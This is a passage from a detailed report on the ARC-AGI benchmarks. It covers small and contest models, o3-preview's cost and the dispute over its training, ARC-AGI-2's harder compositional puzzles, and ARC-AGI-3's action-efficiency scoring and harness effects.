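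Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, about 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It holds the puzzle, a current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer. On the mirror puzzle, an early answer might have the right shape in the wrong columns, and later rounds could move it.

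The design builds on the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has one part that updates quickly and another that updates slowly, an arrangement loosely modeled on the brain. ARC Prize analyzed that model in August 2025 and found that the two-part design added little compared with an ordinary network of similar size, while repeatedly revising answers contributed much more to the score. Training on other puzzles also helped much less than training on the test puzzles' own examples.

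An ordinary network can do about as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. He used the training and evaluation puzzles together, keeping the test outputs hidden, and gave each puzzle its own learned label so that the network could tell the rules apart. The whole run cost 67 cents, and the network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. It also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

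These results are the clearest evidence that a system can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without scale. The small networks beat GPT-4o's direct answers by a wide margin without any training on text. But they can't do anything except ARC puzzles, and in 2025 they still scored below 10% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A year later, according to Faisal, another network that started from scratch, with 76 million weights, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for that version.

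### A loop around a large model

The company Poetiq applied the same idea to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's system has the model write code for a puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs. The model's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

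The loop added 23 points at about 38 times the cost. A supporter of scaling could count this as a success for computation, since spending more raised the score without changing the weights. The foundation points out that a loop helps only if the model already knows enough about the kind of task. Poetiq's solver was also specific to ARC, though the company said the broader system behind it was designed for general use.

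### The offline contest on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize contest rules out this kind of spending. An entry gets 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards, without internet access, to solve 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, an average of three minutes each. Half of the puzzles are semi-private and determine public leaderboard scores during the contest, while the other half are private and decide the winners.

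In 2025 Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, won with the best private score, 24.03%, at $0.20 per puzzle. They adapted the ARChitects' method of test-time training to a pretrained model of up to 4 billion weights, and trained it beforehand on 3.26 million samples made from generated puzzles and variants. NVIDIA noted that their model outperformed much larger and more expensive ones. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new kind of model that fills in and revises the whole grid instead of writing it in order. MindsAI scored 12.64%. Test-time training was still the best method available offline, but it scored far lower than on ARC-AGI-1, where it had reached more than 50%.

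Generated puzzles seem to have stopped helping this kind of model at some point. Nguyen and Trinh trained the released NVARC model further on 1,920 real ARC puzzles, which raised its average semi-private score from 28.96% to 31.72%. Making better use of the four cards raised it to 33.06%. They also tried adding up to 95,993 new generated puzzles, based on 12,000 rules that they had checked were distinct, but none of the resulting models beat the one trained on real puzzles. The model had already practiced on millions of generated samples, so these results are weak evidence about whether it needed generated puzzles at all.

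Program search without any neural network also returned. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a system that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's model, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as evidence that the two approaches work better together. That is plausible, but one run at 31.53% is not enough to show it, because Nguyen and Trinh found that NVARC's model averaged about 29% by itself and that repeated runs typically varied by about two points.

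Results jumped in 2026, when Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came second. ARC Prize had set a target of 85%, but announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that the grand prize would go to the top score regardless, because this was the test's last year in the contest. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

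Frieder gives the best description of how a leading entry worked. The agents that wrote, tested and revised its programs ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the engineering went into fitting the model onto four cards that hold 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder gives its size as 176 billion weights, which would normally take up about 350 gigabytes. The model consists of many small specialized networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the others at three bits per weight, and trained the reduced model to imitate the original. To speed up the large model, a smaller one drafted text for it to check. One of the two versions Frieder selected for the contest had further reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the system's 87.22% on the public leaderboard to the combination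 of these choices, not to any single one.

Nguyen and Trinh used the same model on the same hardware and reached 56.67%. They also removed experts to free memory, and gave the model a tool for checking its programs. The 30-point gap shows how much the methods used around a model can affect its score, though Frieder had changed the model's weights as well. With a different Qwen model, which has 27 billion weights, they raised their score from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of that gain came from better use of the 12 hours, such as giving every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second. The foundation had measured 42.36% for the unmodified model with no time limit.

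In its report on the 2025 contest, the foundation judged that reaching 85% on these puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, while matching human efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. The first claim held up well. The progress shown by the 2026 entries is also hard to explain by model size alone. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is about as large as GPT-3, or smaller by Nguyen and Trinh's figure of 125 billion weights, and it uses only 6 billion of its weights for each word. GPT-3 solved none of the easier puzzles in 2020. Six years later, a model of similar size could solve most of the harder ones because its developers had trained it very differently and the contest teams had it write programs, test them and try again.

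## The o3 result, its cost and the harder second test

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that o3, a new reasoning model, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI's o1-preview, released three months earlier, had scored 18%. The best contest entry that year had scored 55.5% on the private puzzles, but contest teams had to work within a small budget that did not apply to OpenAI.

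The higher score passed the 85% that contest teams needed for the grand prize, but o3 was ineligible because entries had to be open and run offline. Both scores were above the 64% that the average online worker reached on the public puzzles, and below the 97% and 98% of the two original testers. The model was an unreleased version that ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. OpenAI released a different model under the name o3 the following April, and much of what outsiders know about the December result comes from comparing the two.

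### How o3-preview worked

OpenAI has disclosed little about the model's design. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* described three techniques that companies combine in reasoning models. A model can write one very long chain of reasoning. It can build a better chain from pieces of several, for example by backtracking or by having a second model grade the steps. It can also write many chains in parallel and choose an answer by vote. ARC Prize added that nobody outside the companies can be sure which model uses which technique.

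OpenAI told the testers to set a number of samples for o3-preview as well as a level of reasoning effort, so the model evidently attempted each puzzle several times. For each puzzle at the high setting, it made 1,024 attempts and wrote about 43 million words. The high setting used 172 times as much computation as the low one, which suggests about six attempts per puzzle at the low setting if each attempt took the same amount of work.

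Extra attempts help because right answers match one another more often than wrong ones do. Suppose a model solves a puzzle once in 20 tries, and its wrong answers are all different. In six tries, the right answer has only about a 3% chance of appearing at least twice, which it must do to stand out. In 1,024 tries, it appears about 51 times and easily wins the vote. The method fails when the model keeps making the same mistake, because the mistake then wins the vote.

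When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version of the test in March 2025, it classed o3-preview as a system that combines chains of reasoning with search or program synthesis. This fits Chollet's prediction that the winning systems would need program search. But the classification is an outsider's interpretation, and voting over many ordinary chains of reasoning could also have raised the score. ARC Prize wrote that any explanation of the released o3 was speculative without more information about its architecture.

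### What the December result cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so its cost had to be estimated. heise online's *OpenAI o3* quoted the contest organizers' figure of "thousands of US dollars" per puzzle. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the high setting. By April 2025 it had raised this to about $30,000, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, because it now based the estimate on the prices of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model. Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of how much computation it used on each question.

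Estimates of the cost have kept changing. Chollet and colleagues put the high setting at $20,000 per puzzle and the low setting at $200 in their paper on the second version of the test. In December 2025, ARC Prize put the high setting at about $4,500 in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quoted. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the high setting used 172 times the computation of the low one, a low-setting cost of $200 implies $34,400 at the high setting, while a high-setting cost of $4,500 implies only $26 at the low one.

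Estimates of the cost of the 87.5% score therefore range from $300,000 to $3 million for 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so this result would not qualify even at the lowest estimate.

### The dispute over training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. That could mean 300 of the 400 training puzzles, or 600 of all 800 public puzzles, which would include at least some of the public evaluation puzzles. Either way, one can object that o3-preview had practiced on ARC puzzles, while people solve them without practice.

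The foundation answers that the training puzzles exist to be trained on. Its launch post for the second test compares this to learning the symbols of school math before solving equations. A system that has learned what the grids look like still has to find new rules for the hidden puzzles. Contest teams had also trained on ARC puzzles, often more heavily. According to Chollet and colleagues, MindsAI trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles and on generated ones before the contest, and it scored 55.5%. Training on the public puzzles evidently did not guarantee a score of 76%, though MindsAI's model was far smaller than anything OpenAI was likely to use.

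This is a good defense of the result under ARC's rules, but a weaker one under Chollet's definition, which counts anything the system learned in advance as a prior. In June 2024 he had said that a score of 80% might put us on track for AGI, if nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. At the high setting, o3-preview reached that score, but whether it met the condition depends on whether the official training puzzles count as such material.

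Only OpenAI could have settled how much the practice helped, by training the same model without the ARC puzzles and testing it again.

### The released o3

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 is the nearest available substitute for that experiment. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC data, not even on the training puzzles. Some indirect exposure was likely, since the puzzles are online. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at the low setting and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% and 87.5% for the preview.

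Any of several other changes could also have lowered the score, so the missing practice may not explain the whole drop. The released o3 was a smaller model with a different architecture. It could read images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for conversation. OpenAI also said that the amount of computation used in December was not available in the product.

The lower scores were still good for a general product. ARC Prize had found that models writing a single chain of reasoning tended to level off at around 30%, and the released o3 scored much higher than that at the medium setting. It had not been trained directly on the puzzles, so such training cannot have been the only reason for OpenAI's progress.

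At the high setting, the model at first returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles before timing out, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize kept this figure off the leaderboard because earlier answers were more often correct, so the 37 were probably the easier puzzles. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given about 30%, which would have understated the model's performance. By June ARC Prize had a usable result of 60.8% for the high setting.

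### Why a score needs a budget

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues had already illustrated why a search system's score means little without its computing budget. They estimated that Ryan Greenblatt's program-writing system would reach 85% if it wrote about 100 million programs per puzzle. That would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

Greenblatt had scored 43% with 2,048 programs. Reaching 100 million programs takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so the estimate assumes a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling. o3-preview gained 11.8 points from 172 times the computation, or about 1.6 points per doubling. The two rates are not directly comparable because gains usually shrink as a score nears the maximum, but in both cases each further point takes more computation than the last.

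By these estimates, the high setting of o3-preview may have been no cheaper than running Greenblatt's method at enormous scale. The low setting is more impressive. At 2.7 points per doubling, his method would need about 9 million programs per puzzle to match the low setting's 75.7%, and would cost perhaps $2,000 or more, compared with $200 for o3-preview. This extrapolates a long way from one result, but the difference is tenfold, so o3-preview would still be cheaper if the estimate were off by a fair amount.

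A larger budget doesn't always produce a better score. In 2024 ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard for systems that used commercial models, and allowed each entry up to $10,000 of computation, compared with about $10 for entries in the offline contest. The top scores were 53.6% with the large budget and 55.5% with the small one, on different hidden sets. Some reasoning is also unnecessary. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro found the answer after 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

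ARC Prize's figures from June 2025 show how much cost can change a ranking. The last column here divides the cost per task by the share of puzzles solved:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (low) | 75.7% | $200 | $264 |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | $0.82 |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | $4.16 | $7.02 |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | $0.41 | $0.69 |
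| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $0.37 | $0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.04 | $0.11 |

The most accurate system, o3-preview, costs the most per solved puzzle, and the least accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, costs the least. Which one is best depends on the budget and the score needed. For someone with ten cents to spend on each puzzle, the best choice is Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it can't solve two-thirds of them. For someone with a dollar, it is o3, and for someone with $200 who needs the highest possible score, it is o3-preview.

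ARC Prize therefore plots accuracy against cost and looks for systems that no other system beats on both. Its rule for companies that publish results was "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." In the table, o3 beats o3-pro on both measures, with slightly higher accuracy at about an eighth of the cost.

### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, but Chollet and his colleagues had been working on it since late 2021. The original test had obvious weaknesses by then. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that most of the original puzzles took only one or two steps of reasoning, and that certain kinds of transformation came up repeatedly.

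The new version keeps the old format, but its designers removed from the test sets every puzzle that any team had solved in the 2020 contest, since brute-force search had been enough for those. They also discarded duplicates, meaning pairs of puzzles that a single program could probably solve. The remaining puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas per puzzle.

The main change was that solvers had to combine rules. Chollet and colleagues describe four ways in which the puzzles require this:

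- Several rules apply at once. In one puzzle the solver crops the grid to a framed area, changes the size of the colored objects and fits each into the hole of the same shape.
- Each step depends on the one before. A puzzle may have objects that the solver places one after another, where nobody can tell where the fourth goes without having placed the third.
- The context determines how a rule applies. In one example the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and the color of their outlines determines which side.
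- The puzzle defines its own symbols. In one, small rectangles with holes act as a key: a shape with two holes takes the color of the rectangle with two holes.

The wall puzzle described earlier has one rule: the largest shape slides to the wall. A puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-2 might have every shape slide, from largest to smallest, with each stopping against the one before it. A colored cell in the corner might show whether the shapes move toward the wall or away from it. None of these additions is difficult for a person, but a solver who misses one gets the whole grid wrong.

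The designers had studied where reasoning models failed and wrote new puzzles accordingly. They found that models reliably handled puzzles with one or two rules that applied everywhere. When a puzzle contained symbols, the models checked for symmetry and tried reflections, but did not work out that the symbols stood for something. The designers therefore aimed the new test partly at the weaknesses of models from 2024 and early 2025. Low scores from those models were expected, and are weaker evidence about AI in general than low scores on a test designed without those weaknesses in mind.

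### How people did on the new puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 had no official study of ordinary people. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation brought 407 people into a conference room in San Diego, at most 34 at a time, for 90-minute puzzle sessions. It paid them $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Over 515 sessions they made 13,405 attempts at individual test grids and got 62% of them right, with a median time of 2.3 minutes.

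The designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two tries. They then divided the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. Scores on the public and hidden puzzles are therefore directly comparable, which they were not on ARC-AGI-1.

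The foundation's leaderboard gives a human panel score of 100%, which means only that each puzzle was solved by at least two people. The designers guaranteed this by discarding all other puzzles. As on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle that most people fail can still count as solved if enough people try it.

A typical person scores much lower. At the launch, ARC Prize gave the average as 60%. The later paper reports that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted in the final puzzles, or 75% when the results are first averaged by puzzle. The authors found no clear link between success and occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles, and took this as a sign that the test measures general problem-solving. But the participants were volunteers, and the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* questions whether they were representative of the public.

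The new puzzles require more thought than the old ones. The average time per puzzle is 2.7 minutes according to the paper and about five according to *ARC-AGI-3*, compared with about half a minute for ARC-AGI-1.

### The first scores

McKay reports in *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* that Chollet predicted in December 2024 that o3 could score below 30% on the new test even with heavy computation, while a smart person would still score above 95%. The foundation later estimated, from puzzles that appear in both versions of the test, that o3-preview would score about 4% on the new version at the low setting, and perhaps 15% to 20% with thousands of dollars spent on each puzzle.

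Systems that did quite well on the first version scored almost nothing on the second:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (2024 contest) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 17.0% | 1.6% |

A score of 3% is three or four puzzles out of 120, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. The designers wanted the second test to distinguish more finely between systems, but it barely did so for most of its first year, and ARC Prize kept recommending ARC-AGI-1 for comparing models.

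The score could have fallen so far because errors compound when a puzzle combines several rules. A system that solves 53% of puzzles with one rule would solve only 4% of puzzles with five, if it had the same independent chance of getting each rule right. This is only a rough guide, because real puzzles do not divide into independent rules. Larger grids probably also contributed, since anokas had found that models were already losing track of cells in the larger ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

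By the same calculation, a system that gets each rule right 95% of the time would solve 77% of the five-rule puzzles, and at 99% it would solve 95%. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore produce a sudden jump in the score, and the drop to 3% did not have to mean that the models lacked an entire ability.

### From 3% to 95.8%

The jump came within a year. These are the scores and costs of some leading commercial models in 2025, without any added software for refining their answers:

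| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI o3 (medium) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| June | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December | Google Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December | OpenAI GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December | OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |

ARC Prize (2025) ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first among verified commercial models on 5 December, and the GPT-5.2 models overtook it within days. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about eight times as much as the ordinary GPT-5.2 and scored 1.3 points higher, a difference of one or two puzzles.

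Every model in the table except GPT-5.2 Pro cost between about $1 and $2.50 per puzzle, and the best score in that price range rose from 3% to 53%, so the improvement did not come from spending more money on each puzzle. Companies may still have used more computation, since a dollar bought more of it by the end of the year. The table also excludes training costs.

The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell sharply. ARC Prize reported in a December 2025 post that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, slightly better than o3-preview's best score a year earlier. It called this a 390-fold gain in efficiency, using the estimate of $4,500 per puzzle for o3-preview. With the earlier estimates of $3,000 and $30,000, the gain would be about 260-fold or 2,600-fold.

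In 2026 the leading models scored well above the average person on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's list of results gives 89.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June and 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described that model's cost per task as negligible. GPT-6 reached 95.0% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, or 115 of the 120 puzzles, in November. The best models now differ by only a puzzle or two.

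ARC-AGI-2 is still useful for comparing models below the top. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but 60.4% and 78.1% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on the first test and 23.5% on the second. The extra rules evidently still make puzzles hard for models that have no trouble with simpler ones.

The 2026 contest provides the strongest evidence on cost, because every entry had to work within the same limits on hardware and time. ARC Prize valued that much computation at about $50 in 2025, or about 20 cents for each of the 240 puzzles. The winning entry scored 91.25%, which was higher than anyone had scored on the easier version by the end of 2024, at any cost.

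### Whether cost measures efficiency

ARC Prize began reporting a cost with every score in March 2025. It argued that unlimited brute-force search could eventually solve ARC, but that this would not be intelligence, which is "about finding the solution efficiently, not exhaustively." It chose cost as its first measure of efficiency because it considered money the most direct way to compare people with machines.

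The 2019 definition concerns information, and its formula has no term for computation or money. Under that definition, a system's intelligence depends on how it learns, and the resources needed to run the finished skill program don't count. ARC Prize's launch post expands efficiency to include how a system deploys its abilities as well as how it acquires them.

The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. A program that looked up stored answers would cost almost nothing per puzzle, but it would score zero under the formula because it would have nothing left to generalize to. A brute-force search that started with only a few simple operations could score well under the formula, since it would have small priors and would see only the examples, but it might be extremely expensive to run. Cost per task also excludes spending on training. A company can spend heavily on practice puzzles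 beforehand and then answer each test puzzle cheaply, which is how Chollet said developers buy skill.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In April 2025, o3 cost $2.52 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at the medium setting. In June it cost $0.83 at the high setting, even though ARC Prize had found that the high setting used more tokens to reach the same answers. The price per token must have fallen. Measured by cost, o3 looked about three times as efficient, although it was probably using more tokens per puzzle.

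The comparison with people is even less reliable. ARC Prize puts the human cost at $17 per puzzle, based on what it paid its testers, and estimates that the true minimum is between $2 and $5. It lists the same $17 for both the average person's score of 60% and the panel's 100%. That is probably the cost of one person's attempt, in which case the panel's result cost several times more, because several people had to try each puzzle. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* uses the testers' pay to argue that GPT-5.2, at $1.90 per puzzle, was already cheaper than people.

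In September 2026 ARC Prize pointed out that such fees mostly pay for a person's time and willingness to take part. It suggested that the brain's energy use was closer to what one pays for when running a model. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents, and a 2.7-minute puzzle costs about 0.02 cents. GPT-5.2 therefore cost about a ninth as much as a person based on fees, but about 10,000 times as much based on brain energy. The energy comparison is unfair to the model, since its price also has to cover hardware and staff.

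Cost per task is still worth reporting because it keeps companies from presenting a score that took a million dollars of computation as equal to one that took fifty dollars. It also accounts for the computation that the formula ignores. Chollet and colleagues call it a proxy for efficiency, which is about right for computing efficiency but not for learning efficiency.

This may explain why the foundation claimed in December 2025 that closing the efficiency gap on these puzzles needed new science, even though by its own measure the best models already cost less than its human testers. If the claim was about money, the 20-cent winner of 2026 refuted it within a year. The claim is easier to defend if it was about how much a system has to be taught beforehand, which cost per task does not measure.

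Grid puzzles could not have measured learning efficiency much better than they did. Every solver gets the same few examples, so experience on each puzzle is fixed, and nobody can measure the priors of a large language model. A test can show how much experience a system needs only if the system can choose how much to gather. In 2026, ARC Prize itself distinguished cost efficiency, which concerns computing resources, from action efficiency, which concerns how much a player needs to interact with an unfamiliar environment.

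## ARC-AGI-3: counting actions in games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It has 135 short games with no instructions and no stated goal, so a player has to learn each one by playing it. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time.

### A game from the first screen to the last level

The player sees a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Each game allows some of seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. After every action the player sees the next frame, sometimes after a short animation. Nothing moves between actions, so fast reflexes don't help.

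Here is an invented game that follows the foundation's design rules. The first screen shows a blue square on a black field with gray walls, a yellow outline of the same size, and a row of white cells along the bottom. The player knows only that four keys and clicking are available.

1. The first key sends the blue square up until it hits a wall, and one white cell disappears. The other keys send the square down, left and right. When it stops inside the yellow outline, a new screen appears, so filling the outline was evidently the goal.
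2. The outline is now in the middle of the field, where no wall will stop the square. The player discovers that clicking a faint red patch makes it solid, and uses the patch as a stop.
3. An orange square appears, with its own outline. It always moves the opposite way to the blue one, and both have to be in place at once.
4. A green strip turns any square that crosses it into an L shape, and one of the outlines is L-shaped.
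5. Both squares need red stops, and a stop that helps one gets in the way of the other.
6. The last level combines everything. The row of white cells is so short that the player has to plan the whole route, because the level starts again when the row runs out.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test. Exploration is pressing keys and clicking on things to see what happens. Modeling is turning those observations into rules that predict the next frame, such as "the square slides until something stops it". Goal-setting is deciding what to aim for when nobody states the goal, which here means guessing that an outline is something to fill. Planning and execution means choosing a series of moves, carrying it out and revising it after a surprise. The grid puzzles had mainly tested modeling.

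Real games have at least six levels, and the longest public one has ten. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go". They rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, but were more lenient with the easy opening levels. For example, random play wins the first level of the public game ls20 about once in 355 tries. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This test applies the idea behind Chollet's formula that shared information makes a program shorter.

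### Actions as a measure of experience

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the test Chollet would have preferred in 2019, which scores a solver by how much feedback it needs. Every action produces one round of feedback, and the score counts all of a player's actions on a first attempt, including those used to learn how the game works as well as those used to win it. The number of actions is a rough stand-in for experience in his formula.

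The designers also intended the action count to stand for time, computation and risk. It works fairly well for risk, since a player who makes fewer moves has fewer chances to lose, but not for computation, because reasoning doesn't count as an action. A model can consider thousands of moves before making one, and its score will be the same as if it had made that move at once. The count also doesn't adjust for priors, so a system that had practiced on many similar games would need fewer actions and score higher.

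### The scoring formula

The foundation calls the score Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that the model completes, h is the human baseline in actions and a is the number of actions the model took:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, h / a is 0.5 and the level score is 0.25, or 25%. A model that takes 25 actions gets 64%, and one that takes 100 gets 4%. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline to save money, so a level that would have taken 101 actions scores 0%.

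Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k, level l has weight l, and the game score is:

E = min(Σ l for levels 1 to k / Σ l for levels 1 to n, Σ (l × S) for levels 1 to n / Σ l for levels 1 to n)

The first term caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average of E over all games.

In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. A model that finishes every level with twice the baseline's actions scores 25%. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and completes no others scores 6/21, or 28.6%. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model completed few levels.

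The foundation squares the ratio because it considered a score of 50% too generous for a player who needs twice as many moves as people do. The forum user momom2 objected in *momom2's shortform* that squaring punishes below-human performance "for no reason" and makes the score informative only near the human level. The complaint is reasonable for the early scores, which squaring pushed closer to zero.

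The paper also gives two different caps on a level score, 115% in its text and 132% in its printed formula, which squares the 1.15. The difference matters only for very good players. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on each of six levels and a model takes 17 or fewer on each of the first five. It can then take 25 actions on the last level and still score 100% for the game under the 115% cap, or 45 under the printed formula. Either way, a model can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, contrary to what the foundation has claimed.

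### How the testers set the baseline

The foundation tested members of the public at a center in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions three days a week. The paper reports 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number as 458. Each person had one attempt at a game, though they could restart the level they were on. They received the same short prompt as the models. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30, but the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation discarded sessions in which people hurried from game to game looking for easy ones.

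About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The human score of 100% depends on this rule, as it does for ARC-AGI-2, so it is a poor guide to how a typical player performs. The figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete wins in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for selecting data to get a striking result. The accusation seems too strong, since the foundation published its selection rule. But the two figures do measure different things. The human one counts games that at least two people in a group could finish, and the AI one measures how efficiently a single system played.

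The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. When an even number of people complete a level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four people the baseline is the third-lowest count. On the last level of bp35, which only two people reached and completed, the baseline would be the higher of their two counts.

The foundation originally based the baseline on the second-best player. It changed this in April 2026 because a lucky early choice in at least one level could produce a baseline that nobody else could match. It also raised the cap on a level score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

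An average person scores well below 100% on this scale, because half of the people who complete a level are slower than the median and many others never complete it. momom2 estimated from the published graphs that the human average was 40% to 80%. OpenAI later calculated from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The best score rose from 0.5% at the launch to 100% eight months later, but the scores in between are hard to compare because the foundation changed how it ran the models. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations and stores its notes. The standard harness is the same for every model and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter, which the foundation introduced in September, uses the maker's own memory features. These are scores on the 55 semi-private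 games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

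Faisal gives Fable 5.2's standard score as 81.2%, while Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", gives 79%. Fable 5.2's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which does not name the harness, but it is presumably an adapter score because it is so much higher. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on either standard figure, but Astra came out ahead with the adapter, so which model ranks first depends on the harness.

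Claude Opus 5's score in July was about four times the previous record. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it finished five public games that no model had finished before.

Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the two figures came from different harnesses and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, OpenAI's best score still rose eightfold in less than two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

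A model could do well on the grid puzzles and still do poorly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### What went wrong in 160 early runs

The games record every move, so researchers can see how a model went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors.

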